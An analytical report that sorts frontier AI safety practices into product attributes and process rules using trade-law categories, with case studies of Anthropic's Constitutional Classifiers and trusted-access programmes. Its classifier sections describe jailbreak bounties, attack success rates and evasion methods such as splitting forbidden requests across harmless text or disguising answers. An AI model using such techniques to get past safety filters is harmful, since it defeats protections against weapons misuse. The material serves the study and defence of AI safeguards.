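# Classifying frontier AI safety practices as product attributes or production-process rules

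## Where the distinction between product rules and process rules comes from

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, follow a growing set of safety practices. Some change the product a customer gets, such as making a chatbot refuse to help with a nerve agent. Others govern only how the company makes and keeps the model, such as a rule on who may copy its files or a policy that protects employees who report problems. The difference matters because governments have begun to write such practices into law, and older research on trade suggests that product rules and process rules spread between countries in different ways.

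The terms "product standard" and "process standard" come from environmental and trade law. A product standard governs the good itself, including its contents, performance and size. A process standard governs how a producer makes it. A limit on pesticide residue in food is a product standard, and an inspector can check it by testing a tomato from any shop. A limit on emissions from a cement works is a process standard. The cement is the same whether or not the works had filters, so the inspector has to visit the works. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, counts a tax on the lead content of fuel as a product measure and a limit on water pollution discharges as a process measure.

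### Races to the top and to the bottom

Political scientists took up the distinction in an argument about globalisation. Critics of free trade feared a race to the bottom, in which governments relax their rules to attract or keep investment. Scholars also called this the Delaware effect, after the American state whose company law proved the most favourable to managers. David Vogel answered in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade sometimes makes rules stricter, which he named the California effect. Vogel and Kagan (2002) explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that exporters who want to sell in a large, rich and strict market have to meet its rules. Once they have paid to redesign their goods, they gain if their home government adopts the same rules, because they can then make similar goods for both markets while their rivals at home still have to adapt.

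Vogel accepted that this works mainly for product rules. The usual illustration comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who pointed out in 1995 that steel from a dirty furnace is the same as steel from a clean one, and that a car is the same whether or not the workers who built it had paid sick leave. A foreign steelmaker gains nothing in a market with strict rules by installing the cleaner furnace, because neither the buyer nor the customs officer can tell from the steel which furnace was used.

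Scharpf (2001), in *What Have We Learned?*, traces the category of process regulation to a 1984 work by Rehbinder and Stewart, who used it for environmental rules on production. He applies it to any rule or tax that raises the cost of production without making the product more or less attractive to the consumer, including minimum wages, limits on working time and paid maternity leave. The legal part of his argument is that, under the European Union's free-trade rules, a member state cannot turn away harmless goods because their maker polluted a river or paid low wages. The political part is that exporters lobby for common product standards because they cannot sell an identical product everywhere while standards differ. They have no reason to care about differences in process rules, which do not block exports.

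Stewart had made a similar point about the United States in 1993. A country with strict product rules can protect its industry in the home market by excluding imports that fail them. But strict process rules raise producers' costs in a way the country cannot offset alone, and it cannot stop a multinational from moving its factory abroad.

Holzinger and Knill, in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, predict that product rules will converge upward, provided that the strict country may lawfully keep out non-complying goods and that business and governments value a common standard more than the savings from a lax one. Their example is car exhaust limits. Most American states soon followed California, and manufacturers wanted to avoid going through expensive licensing several times. Process rules that raise costs are predicted to converge downward. Sulphur dioxide limits for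 large combustion plants require filters, which make domestic steel more expensive, so governments come under pressure to loosen the limits. Vogel and Kagan add that strict rules are more likely to spread when the strict market is large relative to the other country's, when it is a major destination for that country's exports, and when compliance costs little compared with the value of access. The cost of following a rule for one market and dropping it for another should also matter. The prediction covers only market pressure, and treaties, campaigners and multinationals' uniform internal rules can also spread process rules abroad.

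### The definition in trade law

Trade lawyers needed a sharper line because treaty obligations depend on it. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, restrains governments from using technical rules as needless obstacles to imports. Its Annex 1.1 defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that lays down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". The WTO explains that the definition includes methods because the way a producer makes something can affect its characteristics, and regulating the method may then be more sensible (reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). An import that fails a technical regulation cannot go on sale.

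Much hangs on the words "their related". They divide production methods into those that bear on the product's characteristics and those that do not, and so leave lawyers with three classes. Cooreman (2016), in *Addressing global environmental concerns through trade*, explains the two that concern production. The trade-law names are clumsy, and each has a plainer equivalent:

- Product characteristics are properties of the finished good, such as the residue on a tomato. The plainer name is a product attribute.
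- A product-related process or production method is a rule about making that leaves a physical mark on the good, such as a ban on spraying tomatoes with a certain pesticide. This is a process rule with product effects.
- A non-product-related process or production method is a rule about making that leaves no such mark, such as an emission limit for a cement works. This is a process rule without product effects.

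A limit on pesticide residue in tomatoes and a ban on spraying them may serve the same purpose, and both may leave the shopper with a cleaner tomato. But an inspector checks compliance with the limit by testing the tomatoes, and with the ban by visiting the field.

How closely a method must be linked to a product to count as "related" is still unsettled. In a 2014 dispute over the European Union's ban on seal products, the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, asked whether a method has a "sufficient nexus" to the product's characteristics, but did not explain what would be sufficient. It held that the hunter's identity and the hunt's purpose are not product characteristics, and left open whether they might be related methods. Cooreman keeps to a physical test, but accepts the objection that shoppers may care about a method they could never detect.

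The agreement has a separate category for conformity assessment procedures, which are the tests, inspections and certificates that confirm a product meets a rule. These procedures specify neither the product's attributes nor how it must be made. Many AI safety duties are of this kind because they require a company to test something or report on it.

### Tuna and dolphins

The standard example of a production method that leaves no trace in the product is catching tuna by encircling dolphins with nets. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath herds of dolphins, and in the 1960s fishing fleets began to net the dolphins to catch the tuna below, which killed many dolphins. The US Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972 and in the 1980s added a ban on fish from countries without an equivalent protection programme. In 1990 the United States banned tuna from Mexico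 and several other countries because of how it was caught, not because of any difference in the tuna itself.

Mexico complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade before the WTO. As Sifonios and Ziegler (2020) recount in *Tuna*, a panel ruled against the United States in 1991, and another did so in 1994 after a complaint by the European Economic Community. Both reasoned that the fishing method does not affect tuna as a product, so they treated the measure as an import ban rather than a domestic rule that also applied to imports. Neither report took legal effect, because adoption required consensus and the United States withheld its agreement. Many trade lawyers nonetheless came to believe that a state may never restrict imports because of how producers make them.

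Trade law now permits some process rules. In 1998, in a case about shrimp nets that killed sea turtles, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a conservation measure based on how a product is harvested can fall within the GATT's environmental exceptions, though it faulted the way the United States had applied the measure. In 2008, Mexico challenged the rules for the American "dolphin-safe" label. It won the early rulings, mainly because the rules were stricter in the waters where Mexicans fished than elsewhere. The United States then tightened the rules elsewhere, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised version in December 2018.

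The legal side of the older argument has weakened. Stewart thought in 1993 that import bans based on production methods were probably illegal, but that claim would now need qualification, at least for WTO law. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, whose rules he describes as stricter. The practical side has held up much better. To police its label, the United States relies on certificates from ships' captains and, for some fishing, from independent observers on board, because inspecting the canned fish would not show how it was caught.

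### How developers make, test, use and sell a frontier model

A frontier model also has a production process. The developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training on example answers, ratings and tasks with checkable results turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers worry about theft of the weights because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

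The developer also tests the model for dangerous abilities. Testers might measure how much further a novice gets on a biology task with the model's help than without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under these policies, such tests typically take place during training, before release and after release.

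In internal deployment, a company's own staff use a model, for example to write code or run experiments. This can happen before any customer uses the model, and even if the company never releases it.

Developers sell AI models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers use it over the internet, through a chat application or an interface for their own software. They receive its answers but not its weights. The developer can put filters around the model, close a customer's account or quickly replace the model with a new version. Users can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

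### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

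Most of these frameworks use thresholds. The developer describes a dangerous ability, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it or comes close. Anthropic, for instance, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR found nine elements that recur across the documents, though few appear in all of them.

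| Element | What it covers | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on the model's behaviour, to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
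| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back or stop a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop work on a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
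| Updating the policy | How the company revises the document | 12 |

These counts date from December 2025, and companies often revise their frameworks. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its index of such documents, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1.

METR's list separates weight security, which is a process rule, from deployment mitigations, which are product rules. If a developer moves its weights to a better-guarded data centre, customers of the hosted model get the same answers as before and cannot detect the move by questioning the model, just as a buyer of steel cannot tell from the steel whether the furnace had a filter. If the developer adds a filter that blocks instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, anyone can discover it by asking the model for those instructions. Eleven of the twelve companies promise both kinds of measure in the same document,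 while Naver's policy has deployment mitigations but no entry for weight security.

Even a single company's safeguards can apply at different stages of a model's life. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards against severe harm before release and security controls during development. Critical, the threshold above High, requires safeguards during development even if the company never releases the model.

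## How to sort a practice

Sorting a safety practice takes three steps. The steps adapt categories from trade law that negotiators and judges developed for physical goods such as tomatoes and tuna.

1. Write down the product boundary, which is a statement of who receives what, and through which channel.
2. Ask whether someone could in principle judge compliance by examining what the buyer receives. If so, the practice is a product attribute.
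3. If not, ask whether a model made without the practice would behave differently for the buyer. If it would, the practice is a process rule with product effects. If it would behave the same, the practice is a process rule without product effects.

A duty to test or report on something usually changes neither the product nor how the company makes it. If such a duty fails Step 2, it skips Step 3 and is classified separately as an "assessment or disclosure duty".

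Here are four rules about nerve agents, sorted for a hosted model:

| Rule | Could an examiner judge compliance from the product? | Would the model behave differently without it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent | Yes | Not needed | Product attribute |
| The developer must remove papers on nerve agents from the training data | No | Yes | Process rule with product effects |
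| The developer must keep the weights in a guarded data centre | No | No | Process rule without product effects |
| The developer must test what the model knows about nerve agents and publish the results | No | Not needed | Assessment or disclosure duty |

### Step 1: write the product boundary

Buyers of the same AI model, including people who use a free version, can receive quite different things. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights file, while a customer of a hosted model gets only its answers. Someone who uses a finished application, such as a phone chatbot, gets a model with filters, account monitoring and a user interface. One developer may offer a single model in all three ways, and each then needs its own boundary between product and production process.

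How a practice is classified can depend on where the product's boundary is drawn. Suppose a law requires a developer to filter out instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. For customers of a hosted model, the filter is a product attribute. If the developer also publishes the weights, people who download the file run it without the filter. The developer may still obey the letter of the law by running the filter on its own servers, but nobody could tell that from the file, which behaves the same either way. For the people who download it, the filter has become a process rule with no effect on the product.

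A practice can also change from a process rule to a product attribute. A digital signature lets anyone who holds a file check that nobody has altered it. A rule that the developer must sign the weights file is a process rule without product effects for customers of a hosted model, because they never receive the file. For someone who downloads the weights, the signature is a product attribute because they can check it.

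Two people who disagree about a class may simply have different products in mind, so it saves time to write the boundary first.

### Step 2: examine what the buyer receives

The examiner in Step 2 gets only what the buyer gets. If the examiner would also have to read the company's records, interview its staff or visit its data centre, the practice is not a product attribute.

"In principle" means that the examiner has plenty of time and skill. Finding out how reliably a model refuses to discuss nerve agents might take many thousands of questions, and few customers would ask that many. The refusal is still a product attribute, because the answers would show how reliable it is. Evidence that only hints at a practice is not enough. If a model knows little about nerve agents, its developer may have removed the relevant papers from the training data, or the data may never have contained many of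 them. Questioning the model can't distinguish these cases, so the rule about removing papers fails Step 2.

A duty to display a label can be a product attribute even when the label describes a production process. The American "dolphin-safe" label for tuna concerns a fishing method that leaves no trace in the fish, yet the WTO's judges treated the labelling rules as a technical regulation. According to *What is a “Technical Regulation” in the TBT Agreement?*, the prevailing view is that labelling requirements fall under the treaty whatever information the label carries. An AI application could carry a similar notice that an outside auditor has approved the developer's security. A duty to display the notice is a product attribute because anyone can see whether it is there, but the security measures remain a process rule because nobody can tell from the application whether the notice is true.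 A duty to send the auditor's report to a regulator is a disclosure duty, because it adds nothing to what the buyer receives.

### Step 3: compare the model with one made without the practice

Step 3 is to compare the delivered model with the one the same developer would have delivered without the practice. Skipping background checks on staff doesn't change the model, but leaving nerve agent papers in the training data probably produces a model that knows more about nerve agents.

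Only a practice's direct effect on how the model behaves counts in sorting it. Almost any rule also changes the model a little indirectly. Money that a company spends on guards can't go to training, and a long security review may delay a release by a month. If these indirect effects counted, no practice would qualify as a process rule.

Answers in Step 3 are often less certain than those in Step 2. Nobody trains a frontier model twice to see what difference one practice made, so the answer usually rests on smaller experiments or on an argument about how training works. Where that evidence is weak, it is better to record the reason along with the class, so that others can check the reasoning.

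### Sort the rule as worded

Two rules can aim at the same result but fall into different classes. "The model must refuse X" is a product attribute. "Train the model by method Y", where Y is a way of teaching it to refuse X, is a process rule with product effects. The wording determines what the developer has to do and where an inspector has to look.

A developer can also follow one rule while breaking the other. One that blocks X with a filter and does no special training follows the refusal rule but breaks the training rule. Another might follow method Y faithfully and still break the refusal rule, because its model answers X when a user phrases the request cleverly.

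A rule that requires effort, such as "Take reasonable steps to make the model refuse X," is a process rule, though it is easy to mistake for a product rule because it mentions refusals. An examiner who gets the model to answer X has not shown that the company broke the rule, because the company may have taken reasonable steps that failed. The rule has product effects if the steps change the model.

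A single sentence in a law often contains several rules. For example, a requirement to test a model, store its weights securely and publish a summary combines an assessment duty, a process rule without product effects and a disclosure duty. The sorter should split such a sentence into separate rules before starting on the steps.

### A hard case: seal products

Trade judges have found the line hard to draw even for boots and fur. The European Union allowed seal products to be sold only if they came from a traditional hunt by Inuit or other indigenous people that contributed to their subsistence, if they were by-products of a hunt to manage marine resources and were sold without profit, or if a traveller brought them in for non-commercial reasons. Canada and Norway challenged these rules at the WTO in EC–Seal Products.

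Much depended on whether these rules laid down product characteristics, and an earlier case seemed to give the answer. In 2001 the Appellate Body considered a French ban on asbestos and products containing it. It reasoned that a ban on the raw fibres alone might not lay down a characteristic, but that the ban on products containing asbestos did so in negative form, by requiring all products to be free of asbestos. In 2013 the panel that first heard the seal case reasoned the same way and found that the rules required products not to contain seal.

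The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2014. It held that it had to consider the whole law, including the exceptions, and that the law's main feature was to admit or exclude products according to who had hunted the seal and why. It also took the difficulty of verifying whether a product contains seal as an indirect sign that the product's contents were not central to the law. The United States welcomed the result, and its trade office, the USTR, pointed out that the law would treat two identical products differently because of the hunts they came from.

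The ruling puzzled other readers. *The EU Seal Products Measure Is Not a Technical Regulation* (2014), a blog post from the month of the ruling, raises the question of whether a ban on all seal products would have counted as a technical regulation. *What is a “Technical Regulation” in the TBT Agreement?* calls the outcome arbitrary. Most of the imports contained seal along with other materials, and the law kept them out unless they met one of the conditions. The ban was meant to answer public outrage at the killing of seals, so it seems odd to treat it as secondary to its own exceptions. On this view, the ban and the exceptions are inseparable, and the judges could have described the law in terms of either one.

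I think the critics have the better of this argument, but

 the three steps avoid most of the difficulty, because they apply to one rule at a time. The Appellate Body had to decide whether a treaty applied to an entire law. Someone sorting practices can take the parts separately. Consider a pair of boots lined with sealskin. "No boots may contain seal" is a product attribute, because a laboratory could in principle test the lining. "Boots may contain seal only if an Inuit hunter killed it" is a process rule without product effects, because the lining is the same whoever the hunter was.

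It is still an open question when a production method is "related" to a product's characteristics. Norway argued that the link exists when following the method determines whether the product can have a particular characteristic. The judges declined to rule because the panel had not examined the point and the parties had hardly argued it. The treaty's negotiating history favours a narrow, physical reading, since Mexico proposed the words "their related" to exclude methods with no bearing on a product's characteristics. But the text does not limit characteristics to physical ones, so a lawyer could argue that a way of catching tuna is linked closely enough to the tuna and that the crew's labour conditions are not. Step 3 follows the physical reading, with the model's behaviour in place of physical properties.

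### Objections to the distinction

Some legal scholars reject the importance that trade lawyers have given to the distinction between products and processes. Robert Howse and Donald Regan argued in *The Product/Process Distinction* (2000) that the text of the GATT gives no basis for treating process rules as illegal in themselves. They thought judges should treat such a rule as an ordinary domestic regulation, not an import ban, if a country applies it equally to domestic and foreign producers. Steve Charnovitz, in *The Law of Environmental "PPMs" in the WTO* (2002), called the supposed illegality of process rules a myth.

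Their argument is about what governments may lawfully do, and the 1998 shrimp ruling partly supported their position. Cooreman points to another possible legal basis in the GATT. A country must not treat imports worse than "like" domestic goods, and judges decide whether goods are alike partly by consumers' tastes and habits. So a country might be able to treat physically identical goods differently if consumers care how producers made them. Even if these arguments are right, they don't change how any practice is classified, because the steps determine only where an examiner would have to look.

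Douglas Kysar raised a different objection in *Preferences for Processes* (2004), arguing that buyers legitimately care how producers make things and that regulators should not dismiss these preferences as irrelevant to the product. Howse later went further, proposing, as Cooreman reports, that a method is related to a product whenever it affects the product's market position, even if it leaves no trace in the product.

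Kysar is right that buyers care how a product is made, but their interest doesn't make the method visible in the product. A hospital might well choose an AI supplier because the company protects whistleblowers, but it can't check this by questioning the model. It has to rely on an audit, a certificate or the company's word, and a rival without such a policy could sell it an identical model with the same promise.

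Howse's proposal would also make the product classes very large. In the seal case, the European Union warned that a loose definition would turn "virtually anything" with some relation to a product into a product characteristic. Official bodies still use the narrower terms, even where buyers have strong preferences. *Trade‑Related Measures Based on Processes and Production Methods*, an OECD working paper, classifies climate rules on the emissions from making and transporting goods as non-product-related, though it also describes private schemes that use sustainability claims to attract consumers.

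Buyers' preferences matter more for predicting which rules will spread. If enough customers trusted the certificate and paid extra for a model with well-guarded weights, weight security would make the product more attractive and so would no longer fit Scharpf's definition of process regulation. Companies might then adopt it in every market without any law. It would still be a process rule without product effects, but the forecast that such rules spread poorly would be wrong here.

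### How courts and laws draw the product boundary

Courts and legislators also differ on what counts as a product. WTO law covers goods and services in different treaties. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, and the Appellate Body's examples of product characteristics include texture, flammability and viscosity, which a chatbot does not have. Governments have long disagreed about whether software sent over the internet is a good or a service, and access to a hosted model looks more like a service. The agreement's classes may therefore have no legal force for hosted AI, although the reasoning behind them still applies.

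In the United States, the question comes up when someone sues over an injury. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on the app. The defendants argued that strict liability did not apply because Character.AI is a service.

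In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed the product claims to proceed. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but some treat the medium that delivers them as one. A Florida court had already held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver. The judge in Garcia similarly treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages, no way to report problems, and characters with human mannerisms.

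The judge also let Garcia proceed with the claim that Google had supplied a component of the app. Under that theory, the app is the finished product and the model is a part of it, as a seat is part of a car. When one company supplies a model and another builds an application around it, anyone sorting a practice must likewise decide in Step 1 whether the product is the model or the application.

The Florida boundary is narrower than the one in Step 1. Under Step 1, a rule about what a chatbot may answer is a product attribute, because the answers are the main thing its customers receive. But under the Florida court's reasoning, a lawsuit about the content of those answers might fall outside product liability.

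The parties agreed to settle before a trial could test the ruling. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle this and similar lawsuits, and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to reopen it or finalise the settlement. The 2025 order is an early decision by one trial judge, who had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true.

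The European Union has settled more of the question by statute. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. Under its preamble, software is a product however it is supplied, including through the cloud or by subscription, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Information and mere source code do not count as products. A hosted model can therefore be a product in European liability law even though the customer never receives a copy.

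Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for a user) under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Lawmakers disagree about whether AI needs further liability rules of its own, as Stanciuc reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

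Liability under the directive can also depend on how a developer delivers a model. Januschewsky explains that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. A developer keeps that control when it hosts a model but gives up much of it when it publishes the weights. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover some open-weight models.

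## Refusals, output filters and access limits

A developer that hosts its own model can check every request before, during and after the model answers. These checks are the clearest examples of product attributes among AI safety practices because customers encounter them in ordinary use, though they also depend on a lot of work that customers don't see.

### What happens to a request

When a customer asks a hosted model how to make a nerve agent, an input classifier typically checks the request first. The classifier is a smaller AI model that only sorts text into harmful and harmless. If it flags the request, the main model never answers, and the customer usually gets a notice. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a user of the coding tool Cursor quotes a notice stating that the request had "triggered restrictions on cyber content" and suggesting a less sensitive prompt.

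A request that gets through reaches the main model, which is trained to decline some requests. When it declines, the customer sees a refusal the model writes. This safeguard is part of the weights, so people who download an open-weight model receive it too, though altering the model may remove it.

If the main model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can cut it off, leaving the customer with a partial answer. In an early test of such a system at Anthropic, a fault let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Although the classifier had worked, the product had failed in a way that anyone examining it could have discovered.

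The developer may later search stored conversations for patterns of misuse that don't show in any single request. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose. Customers can't observe the search, only its consequences, such as a closed account. In June 2026, Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* described a milder consequence, in which Anthropic asks the holders of a small number of accounts flagged for suspicious behaviour to prove who they are.

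A rule against explaining nerve agents is a product attribute whichever layer enforces it. A rule that requires a particular layer is harder to check, because a customer who gets a refusal often can't tell which layer produced it. Such a rule is a process rule with product effects unless it also requires a notice naming the layer.

Account monitoring rules fall into both categories. A duty to search conversations is a process rule without product effects. So is a duty to delete conversations after 30 days, since customers cannot check what the company still stores. A duty to close the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for weapons instructions is a product attribute, because an examiner could open an account, make such requests repeatedly, and see whether the company closes it.

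### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters are the ones Anthropic built for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company made the first generation. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote sample requests and answers for each category. The team multiplied these by translating them, rephrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. It trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the result. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer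 once the estimate passes a set threshold.

Anthropic then paid outsiders to search a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. It offered up to $15,000 for a report. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it nearly impossible to sell.

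The team added many more harmless examples for the second version, reset the thresholds, and ran automated tests using attacks aimed at chemical weapons. Of these attacks, 86% succeeded against a model with only its trained refusals, and fewer than 5% succeeded against the same model behind classifiers. The team had kept only attacks that worked on a model without refusal training, so the 86% figure does not indicate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

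One comparison separates the layers. On a sample of prompts from the first test, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time once it had trained refusals. An input classifier brought the figure down to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The filters were doing nearly all the work. (The starting figure is low because attackers often changed the meaning of a question in order to slip it past the filter.)

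In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces scattered through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. The first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It needed 50% more compute to run, so the team put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious traffic.

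The final version replaces that lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces that activity anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full exchange classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
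|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions. The fall in cost is large and clear. The evidence on security is weaker, because the last row is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, too few to show that the final system is more secure than the two before it.

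Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at about 1% and describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the original 0.38%. Most of that improvement can't come from the new design, because the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073% when the 2026 team reran it.

All of these systems can be broken. The 2026 team recorded four attacks that got the first design to answer all eight questions at half detail or better. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

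An examiner with enough time could measure the success rate of attacks and the rate of mistaken refusals from a customer's account, so both are product attributes, but the examiner could not see the probe from there. This difference matters when drafting laws. If a law passed in 2025 had required "an input classifier and an output classifier", it would have mandated the first design, and the 2026 system, which has no separate input classifier, would arguably have violated it. A law that capped the success rate of attacks would have allowed either design.

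### What the newest models ship with

In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products at the same price. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a Fable classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service notifies the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

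Fable changed several times over the summer because Anthropic retuned its filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic had already set the filters to block many requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin.

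*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users insisted the model had become stupider, and that an outside benchmarking firm showed within a day that the weights were the same and a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In August Anthropic loosened the filters again, cutting Fable's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). When version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos came out in September, Anthropic published scores for both. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the cyber filters had tripped on tasks unrelated to hacking.

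Outsiders can detect and measure a filter from the answers, but they have to test everything the customer receives, including the substitute model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of version 5.1 ran on the substitute model.

The arrangement continues in the current 5.2 versions, released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, finds no difference between the two products except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

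*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, reports that Fable 5 also gives deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, a measure that is harder to classify. An examiner could measure the quality of those answers, so "the model must not give expert help with AI development" would be a product attribute. But an examiner with access only to Fable can't tell whether a weak answer was deliberately degraded or is the best the model can do. "Degrade the answers on AI development" is therefore a process rule with product effects.

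### Trusted-access programmes

Filters hinder people doing legitimate work. A security engineer, for example, may need to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real. Developers have responded with trusted-access programmes, which relax some safeguards for vetted customers.

Anthropic's version for security work is the Cyber Verification Program. Cycode, a software company that joined the program, explains that Anthropic blocks activities with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, for everyone, but lets verified customers carry out activities that attackers and defenders both need, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the program has had three levels of access across the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and only paying customers can join. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form, states that organisations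 that have arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data are not eligible.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that on 30 April OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, two weeks after Anthropic's programme began. The newsletter's writer, who went through Anthropic's process, describes being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon.

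OpenAI gives its restricted model a separate name, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But different customers get different products under the name Opus, and the same is true of Sonnet. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an approval covers only the workspaces a customer assigns it to, so the product can differ even within one company. It can also depend on the sales channel. The Cursor user who complained about blocks had applied for an exemption and learned that it would have to come through Cursor, which did not yet offer one. A classification therefore has to define the product by level of access as well as by name, because "Claude Opus" alone is too vague.

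The vetting in a trusted-access programme is a condition of sale, like a pharmacist's request for a prescription. Nobody can judge from the model how carefully Anthropic checked its applicants. But the programme also changes the product, whereas a prescription requirement leaves the tablets the same for everyone who gets them. Verified customers can get an answer when they ask how to exploit a particular flaw, while other customers are blocked.

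Treating each level of access as a separate product solves this problem. What each version refuses is then a product attribute. Customer vetting is a process rule without product effects, because careless vetting would give more people the permissive version without changing what any version writes. Treating everything sold as Claude Opus as one product would instead make "refuses unverified customers" an attribute of the whole, but an examiner in a buyer's position could not judge that attribute because no buyer receives the whole.

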